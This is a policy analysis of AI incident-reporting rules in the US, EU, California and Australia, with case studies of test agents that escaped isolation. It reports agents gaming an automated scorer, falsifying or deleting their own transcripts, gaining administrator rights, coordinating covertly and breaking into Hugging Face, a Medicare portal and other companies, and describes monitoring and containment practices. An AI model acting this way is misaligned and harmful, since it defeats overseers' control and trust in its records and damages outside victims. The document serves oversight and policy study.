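The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department. Merken and Scarcella describe a pending bill, apparently the same one, that would cover dangerous behaviour such as an attempt to evade human oversight. The bill would cover events that SB 53 mostly leaves out, since three of the four types of incident in the California law require actual harm. Its seven-day deadline is stricter than California's usual 15 days, so the Office of Emergency Services could consider designating the act if it became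 law.

Neither bill has passed. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that the incident-reporting bill stalled, as did a bill, apparently the FRONTIER Act, on the development and deployment of advanced models. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If all Democrats voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

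Wiblin, who wants stronger AI regulation, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting could attract majorities of that size, but says the evidence is less clear than it is for export controls. The reports he has in mind would go to Congress, not the Commerce Department. Congress can hold hearings and change the law, but it would have to rely on an agency to investigate a particular report or fine a company.

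### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

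The signatories committed to finding and fixing safety problems but not to notifying a regulator, and the accord has no reporting deadlines, as Delo points out. A company could find and repair a serious fault without telling anyone in government and still honour the accord.

The signatories agreed to their first deadlines two months later, when they met task force members on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that date.

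The auditor is the most promising part for checking a developer's account, because it could compare an incident report with the developer's own logs. But the company hires the auditor, and the White House did not mention any duty to send the findings to a public authority. The milestones concern models and internal controls. None of them covers records of chip use, although the signatories include Nvidia, which designs chips, and companies such as Google and Meta, which own large numbers of them.

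### The task force's October statement

The Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior officials that Trump set up to shape federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael, a senior technology official at the Defense Department.

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a live government website, the task force declared that AI companies must report and remedy such incidents. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), it described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the declaration a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

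The statement did not specify a penalty or a means of enforcement. Delo notes that the task force is not a regulator and that no federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government. The statement therefore seems to rely on political pressure and the threat that agencies will use other laws. That threat was credible in October. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

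The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and assigned Michael to build a reporting system. Developers would use it to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling the government's approach. Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules. Four weeks later, Michael was still describing progress towards national reporting standards, so companies were under orders to report before the government had told them exactly what to report or how.

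### Control incidents and the ten practices

On 16 October, three federal agencies issued voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents that occur during the training and testing of AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance is mainly for organisations whose agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, though deployers can use it too.

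National Law Review describes two new definitions. A "control incident" is a significant, "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaches the rules or safeguards its operator set up to keep it within its task or under human supervision. A "control near-miss" falls short of a control incident but creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, emphasises that an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

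This definition is much broader than California's list. If Calder's agent broke into the hospital's server on its own initiative, that would be a control incident, whether or not a patient came to harm. An attempt that the hospital's firewall stopped could also count if the agent had already bypassed Calder's own controls. Actions other than hacking can qualify too, such as an unauthorised payment or an unauthorised message to an outsider.

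The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused. If the agent deleted the hospital's records because a criminal had hidden that command in a web page it read, the guidance would treat the deletion as instructed, and the event would not be a control incident. The hospital would suffer the same damage either way and could not tell the difference from its own server logs. Only the agent's inputs and activity log would show where the command came from, and the developer or the logistics company holds those. An agency receiving a report would therefore depend on one of them to classify the event correctly.

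The ten practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting:

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls<br>2. Prepare staff and the organisation | Give agents the least access they need; hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors | Keep agents away from logs; plant decoys that reveal an escape |
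| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Contain and shut down the activity | Save model weights and the agent's refused requests; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly | Send victims a timeline and transcripts |

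The fifth practice addresses a weakness of the EU's Code of Practice, under which the logistics company could delete its logs before anyone asked for them. Organisations that follow the guidance keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. They have people check the key facts, and they also cross-check those facts with models from a different family than the one involved. But the guidance cannot force a company to keep anything. National Law Review also warns that keeping so much evidence may conflict with a company's retention schedules and privacy obligations.

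Under the agencies' guidance, a company first makes any reports the law requires, such as cybersecurity reports to CISA. It can then send details of control incidents and near misses to specialised centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on which systems it compromised. They also want developers to share the lessons of an incident with infrastructure providers, but they do not ask those providers to send records of a customer's chip use to the government.

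The NIST centre, known as CAISSI, is also the government's main body for testing AI. Delo puts its annual budget at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. If many developers sent logs and near-miss reports, CAISSI might struggle to analyse them all.

California could in principle designate the practices under SB 53, since the statute allows guidance documents to be designated. But sharing information with NIST and the NSA is voluntary, so the practices are unlikely to count as equivalent to the report that SB 53 requires within 15 days. They may still influence court cases, where National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably.

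### The November proposal to limit liability

On 12 November, a month after warning developers that they might face consequences if they did not report incidents, the task force changed its approach. Officials urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report, relays this account from Bloomberg's interview with an unnamed official. The official said that the standards agencies had used to take action after cyber incidents might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing information.

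Other reports describe different beneficiaries of the liability relief. Geller writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the relief is for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes a discussion about encouraging operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences.

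If the hospital in Lyon were in the United States, relief for victims would protect it with little loss of accountability, because agencies could still act against Calder. Relief for AI companies would protect Calder, which could leave nobody answerable to a federal agency for the agent's behaviour.

The proposal does not bind the agencies. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the government did not specify in its statement which sectors would have to report, whether reporting would be voluntary, or whether any new protection would replace or extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. That 2015 law, which was due to expire in December, protects companies when they monitor their networks and exchange information about digital threats.

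### Should candid reports be protected?

Hoefer points out that a candid report may explain exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers could use those details to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove negligence. The argument for protecting reports is that a company that fears this can file on time and still leave out the most useful details.

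Developers have some grounds for this fear. The FTC's chairman helps lead the task force that is building the reporting system. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, whose duties include coordinating criminal and civil enforcement and serving as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Without a rule that separates reporting from enforcement, a developer can't be sure who will read its report.

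The October practices do not address legal privilege, the right to withhold certain communications with lawyers from an opponent. National Law Review advises companies to investigate incidents under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve privilege. An agency might then receive a brief factual notice while the company's lawyers kept the full analysis of the cause.

US aviation has long encouraged candour by letting pilots report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional, non-criminal violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or deliberate violations, so it encourages early reports of smaller failures without excusing the most serious conduct.

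Critics object that developers need stronger reasons to prevent incidents. Several senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. They argue that this would give companies more incentive to stop attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. If a developer could avoid federal enforcement by reporting an attack afterwards, it would have less reason to spend money on preventing one.

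Critics can also point to the industry's record of late disclosure. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of similar incidents, often weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA. These delays may show that companies conceal bad news unless the law forces them to disclose it, or that fear of liability made them hesitate. Most of the incidents took place when developers had no general federal duty to report, so they are weak evidence of how companies would behave if reporting were compulsory and the law protected those that reported promptly.

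Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to report a critical safety incident on time, but the incident itself does not automatically bring a penalty. The act also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. However, the Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to other state agencies, and if the report reveals that the developer broke its own safety framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty for that.

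A narrower version of the November proposal could protect companies that report promptly and preserve their logs, while still letting agencies act against those that conceal an incident or ignore a known fault. Shorouk News mentions the 12-month limit but no such conditions. Even a generous federal policy would have limited value to Calder, because federal agencies control only their own enforcement and cannot waive California's penalties or stop the hospital from suing.

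## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. As in the invented break-in at Lyon, the evidence was split between the developer and the victim. OpenAI reported the breach to the EU, but California officials said their law did not require a report.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and was relying on an isolated environment to contain them. Some tasks were mistakenly impossible to solve. Agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat, began exchanging messages and found a way onto the internet.

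Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | During training runs, agents start leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. By 26 May some have reached the internet without permission, and an internal team notices such activity at about this time. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a cybersecurity test gain administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
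| 4–7 July | The service fails. OpenAI discovers the compromise, takes the service offline and resumes testing on 7 July. |
| 8–10 July | Agents create a new message board, reach the internet again and find exposed Hugging Face credentials. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI agent. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
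| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. It informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' role. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, publish theirs. |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

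OpenAI's logs recorded the attack, but its staff connected the agents to the breach only by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account.

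### Why the EU received a report

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told the Commission about the breach before announcing it, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That briefing may not have been a formal incident report, the date of which is not public. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed a formal report but declined to say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). That article links the report to a different incident, in which OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack and not the wiki incident, so the spokesman was probably referring to Hugging Face.

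The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July. Counting from that day, the deadline was 25 July. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed its report by then.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act made the breach reportable but may not cover future incidents. The clearest basis appears to be the AI Office's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. That category may not include a model's attack on someone else's systems, but the agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The damage to Hugging Face might also count as serious harm to property.

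OpenAI may have had a defence under the Act's research exemption. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers argue this exemption means the Act does not apply to testing. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If the exemption protects only models that are not yet on the market, it would cover most of the agents but not those running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

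OpenAI's decision to report doesn't settle the question, since a company may report out of caution. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be. OpenAI filed no report after researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, which suggests the company interprets the duty to report narrowly.

The Commission could not yet enforce the duty to report when the breach happened, but by 1 September it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. In the requests, the Commission asks, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

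### Why California did not

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In the remarks the site quoted, he did not say which part of the definition the attack failed to meet.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already compared the attack with the statute in July. They concluded that none of the three categories requiring actual harm applied. The remaining category concerns a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions, all of which must hold:

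- **Deception.** The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The August reports showed that many had looked for ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts, which makes this condition easier to meet. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They mostly wanted to fool an automated scorer.
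- **Setting.** The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were in an evaluation, but it tested their ability to attack assigned targets, not to deceive OpenAI. This condition is arguably met.
- **Risk.** The incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because a breach with limited financial damage is far removed from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the statute has in mind.

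California therefore probably based its decision on the risk condition, though that is an inference. Snow also spoke 16 days before the August reports, so he did not have their published evidence of tampering. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The state may still obtain records, because Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits.

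Other rules lead to different answers on the same facts:

| Regime | Would it require a report? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably yes | The Commission confirms that OpenAI filed a report; the legal duty is an inference |
| California's SB 53 | No | Statement by a state official |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Probably not | Inference: both use California's definition, and New York's act is not yet in force |
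| US federal law in July | Probably not | Inference: no general duty existed, and the rule for public companies did not apply to OpenAI or Hugging Face |
| US state data-breach laws | Only if the agents exposed certain personal information | Inference: the duty would fall on Hugging Face, and OpenAI mentions only "limited internal data" |
| US agencies' guidance of October 2026 | No, because reporting is voluntary | Inference: the attack would count as a "control incident", since the agents acted uninstructed and broke through OpenAI's controls |

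### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models for their analysis.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied all of the investigators' main data: a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity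 on the board.

For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators then substantially revised their report. An authority that received only the first set could badly underestimate how many agents were involved, even if the developer had chosen its search terms in good faith.

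The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the cause. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test online, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that were looking for information about the scorer.

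OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. This left out the warning signs in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. The two sides also agreed to exclude several questions:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security compromise extended
- how the agents' behaviour arose during training
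- whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate

A regulator judging compliance would want answers to most of these. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but said little about OpenAI's organisational failures.

The investigators could not settle every question within their scope. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and they could not question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents already had administrator rights over a cluster that ran it, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although all the falsified entries they found were small and obvious tests.

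The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

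### Whether anyone used a compute provider's records

Neither OpenAI nor METR reports using a compute provider's records. OpenAI relied on its own monitoring, information from Hugging Face, and files from the outside storage account.

Agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched part of the attack from it. OpenAI quotes Modal's statement that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", but does not mention receiving any logs from Modal.

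Neither organisation names the owner of the chips that ran the agents. OpenAI does mention a public cloud, so it probably rented at least part of the research environment from a provider that would have had its own billing and network records. Those records might show when data left the environment, though not why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Agents with administrator rights in OpenAI's account would have found it much harder to alter the provider's copy, so it could have helped address METR's doubts about tampering.

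The security company CrowdStrike may have come closest to seeing what happened in both OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's. OpenAI (2026) wrote in a 29 July update to its first announcement that CrowdStrike was helping to check OpenAI's understanding of what the models did in the two networks. But OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, so legal privilege may protect the full analysis from disclosure.

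### GovAI's seven recommendations

The research organisation GovAI blames weak reporting rules for the public's dependence on voluntary disclosures and independent researchers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September 2026, recommends that lawmakers:

1. make near misses reportable
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
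4. require more reliable attribution of actions to agents
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours, which would encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry

Covering evaluation and internal use would end the dispute over the EU's research exemption. The follow-up checks would address another gap, because METR's agreement excluded any assessment of the plan of action OpenAI has published.

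### Near misses

The breach supports the case for reporting near misses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

A legal duty to report the alert of 27 June would have helped only if the deadline was short enough. If California had required near-miss reports within its usual 15 days, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, after the attack had begun. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have arrived by 30 June. Under either deadline, a report on the unauthorised internet access of late May would have arrived a month before the attack.

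But someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise the near miss. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. A reporting duty might have made staff report such signs to leaders sooner, but it could not guarantee that anyone would understand them.

The main objection to reporting near misses is the volume of reports. OpenAI calls cheating on tests a long-standing problem that affects all current leading language models, and it reviewed millions of model runs after the breach. If every attempt to cheat counted as a near miss, no authority could read all the reports. A narrower rule might cover only agents that gain administrator rights or internet access that the developer meant to deny them. That rule would have covered the events of May and June, but not an agent that looked up an answer on a website it was allowed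 to visit.

To reduce the burden further, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a simple notice first and the details later, or combine less urgent events in periodic, anonymised reports. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's RAISE Act, that the law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They want shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, and common standards for what a report contains.

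Authorities would face costs too. METR's team used $400,000 of credits on a narrow investigation of one incident. That is nearly 3% of the annual budget of CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, and it excludes salaries.

### Preserving data and identifying agents

A company must decide which records to keep before it knows which ones matter. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test, and the outside investigators reviewed the transcripts of about 1,300. If a preservation duty covered only agents already under suspicion, the other agents' records could be lost before investigators widened their search. Many of the transcripts were missing some activity, and none had exact times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct the times and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

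GovAI's proposal to specify what developers must keep could therefore include time-stamped records of actions and copies of logs stored where agents cannot reach them. It would also have to cover outside access to what is kept. OpenAI kept its research model's weights after the attack, but METR couldn't run the model to test its behaviour.

Preserving the logs of this attack is risky because they contained working credentials and details of how to exploit Hugging Face's systems. Anyone who stole the logs could repeat parts of the attack. Replacing the credentials and fixing the flaws reduces that risk, but the logs would still need strong protection.

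Identifying agents may be harder. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI linked it to its own models four days later. Requiring agents to carry an identifier might help in ordinary cases, but an identifier might never have reached Hugging Face in this one, because the agents used other people's credentials and sent traffic through a Modal customer's application. Records from the companies whose services the agents passed through could have been a better way to trace them, though requesting those records might expose information about uninvolved customers.

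Matias and Zhang also point out that anyone can download and run an open model, so its original developer may never see what it does. They therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain. This proposal could extend to compute providers.

### Compulsory investigations

METR's work shows that outsiders can add facts and correct a developer's explanation. Because the investigation was voluntary, OpenAI decided who investigated, which dates they examined and which data they saw. GovAI points out that the EU does not require independent investigations of incidents. However, the AI Office can now appoint experts to evaluate a model.

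A compulsory investigation could cover the omitted questions, but it might be slower and less cooperative. OpenAI invited METR's team back twice, raised its usage limits and let it speak at length with nine researchers. A company that expected a fine might offer only what the law required. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation that included the causes in training could take weeks or months. It suggests that narrower initial investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

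Confidentiality would remain a problem even if an authority chose the investigators. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and required it to paraphrase others to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. An authority could let its investigators see everything and publish a shorter version, as long as the company could not decide alone what to leave out.

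## Incidents whose records were split between developers, evaluators and victims

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old test records for similar events. They found that their models had broken into a government health portal and several companies, filed visa applications with the US State Department and sent a false tip to the police. Several of the affected organisations had not noticed until a developer told them.

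### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November.

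OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 35 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until 19 September.

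ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

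The government's first account was incomplete. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister said in September that the agent's visits to three other government sites, including the institute's, appeared "entirely normal". The November timeline includes the agent's failed attempt to get the institute's non-public data, which many definitions would treat as a near miss.

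OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agency's cybersecurity team then checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything OpenAI had not described. This check was independent of the developer, but it required logs that had been kept for 12 weeks. A victim that deleted its logs every month would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

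### What Australian law could require

Australia appears to have had no law requiring OpenAI to report the breach. A briefing prepared for the responsible minister on 18 September stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. In October the government was still considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI said it would welcome such a requirement.

The Privacy Act places duties on organisations that hold personal information. Services Australia has 30 days to assess whether it must report a suspected data breach. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an audit finding that, between July 2019 and June 2025, the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time. The duty probably did not arise here, because there was no sign the agent had reached personal information. Even if the duty had arisen, it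 would have fallen on Services Australia, which did not know about the breach.

Authorities might be able to obtain OpenAI's records through criminal law. Australia prohibits computer intrusions, and a government taskforce is considering whether the breach was an offence. But a prosecutor would have to show whose intent counts when an agent acts without instructions. OpenAI's security team is in San Francisco, so Australian police would probably need the company's cooperation or help from US authorities to get the logs.

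The parliamentary inquiry also relied on OpenAI's cooperation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

### One evaluator and four developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used Irregular, an Israeli company, to test their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The test computers should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them online, and some models attacked real organisations.

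Irregular has confirmed that the incidents at all four developers were part of the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). The Hugging Face breach was separate and began in OpenAI's own test environment.

| Developer | What its models did | Who found out first | Who told the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into the systems of three organisations, with a fourth incident found later | Anthropic, from its transcripts | Anthropic |
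| Google | Broke into three companies in May | Apparently Irregular, which told Google in late July | Unclear: Google says it made sure they knew |
| Meta | Broke into a third-party service | Unclear: Irregular says it told Meta in late July | Unclear: Irregular says affected organisations were contacted |
| OpenAI | Reached the live internet in tests presented to them as simulations | Unclear: Irregular says it told OpenAI in late July | Unclear: Irregular says affected organisations were contacted |

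The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three victims, reaching two, neither of which had detected the intrusions.

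In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the attack only from its own transcripts. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

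Google's model guessed a password to enter one company's service and used login details from public repositories to enter two others, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Google did not think the incidents warranted public disclosure, because they had caused no harm. It confirmed them only in September, after press enquiries.

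Irregular and Anthropic give different accounts of who alerted whom. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. Anthropic says it notified Irregular. Both could be true if Anthropic's message prompted Irregular to check its other customers' tests, but neither company confirms this in its statement.

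It is also unclear who was responsible for monitoring the tests. Anthropic held transcripts of its models' reasoning and actions, and it concedes that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. US Representative Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic to ask whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. He also complained that Anthropic had neither answered his August question about earlier warning signs nor released its logs.

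Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act would require an evaluator like Irregular to report. If the evaluator notices a break-in first, the developer's reporting period may not start until the evaluator tells the developer. Even if each developer reported, an authority could receive four separate accounts of models attacking outsiders without realising that they all stemmed from one supplier's mistake. A duty on evaluators to report faults in shared test environments would make that connection much easier to spot.

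A developer can impose some duties by contract. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes practices that outside evaluators must now commit to before they run models with reduced safeguards. But a public authority could not normally enforce such a contract, and one developer's terms would not protect the victims of another developer's model.

### What Anthropic's first search missed

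In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found no other incidents as severe as the first four.

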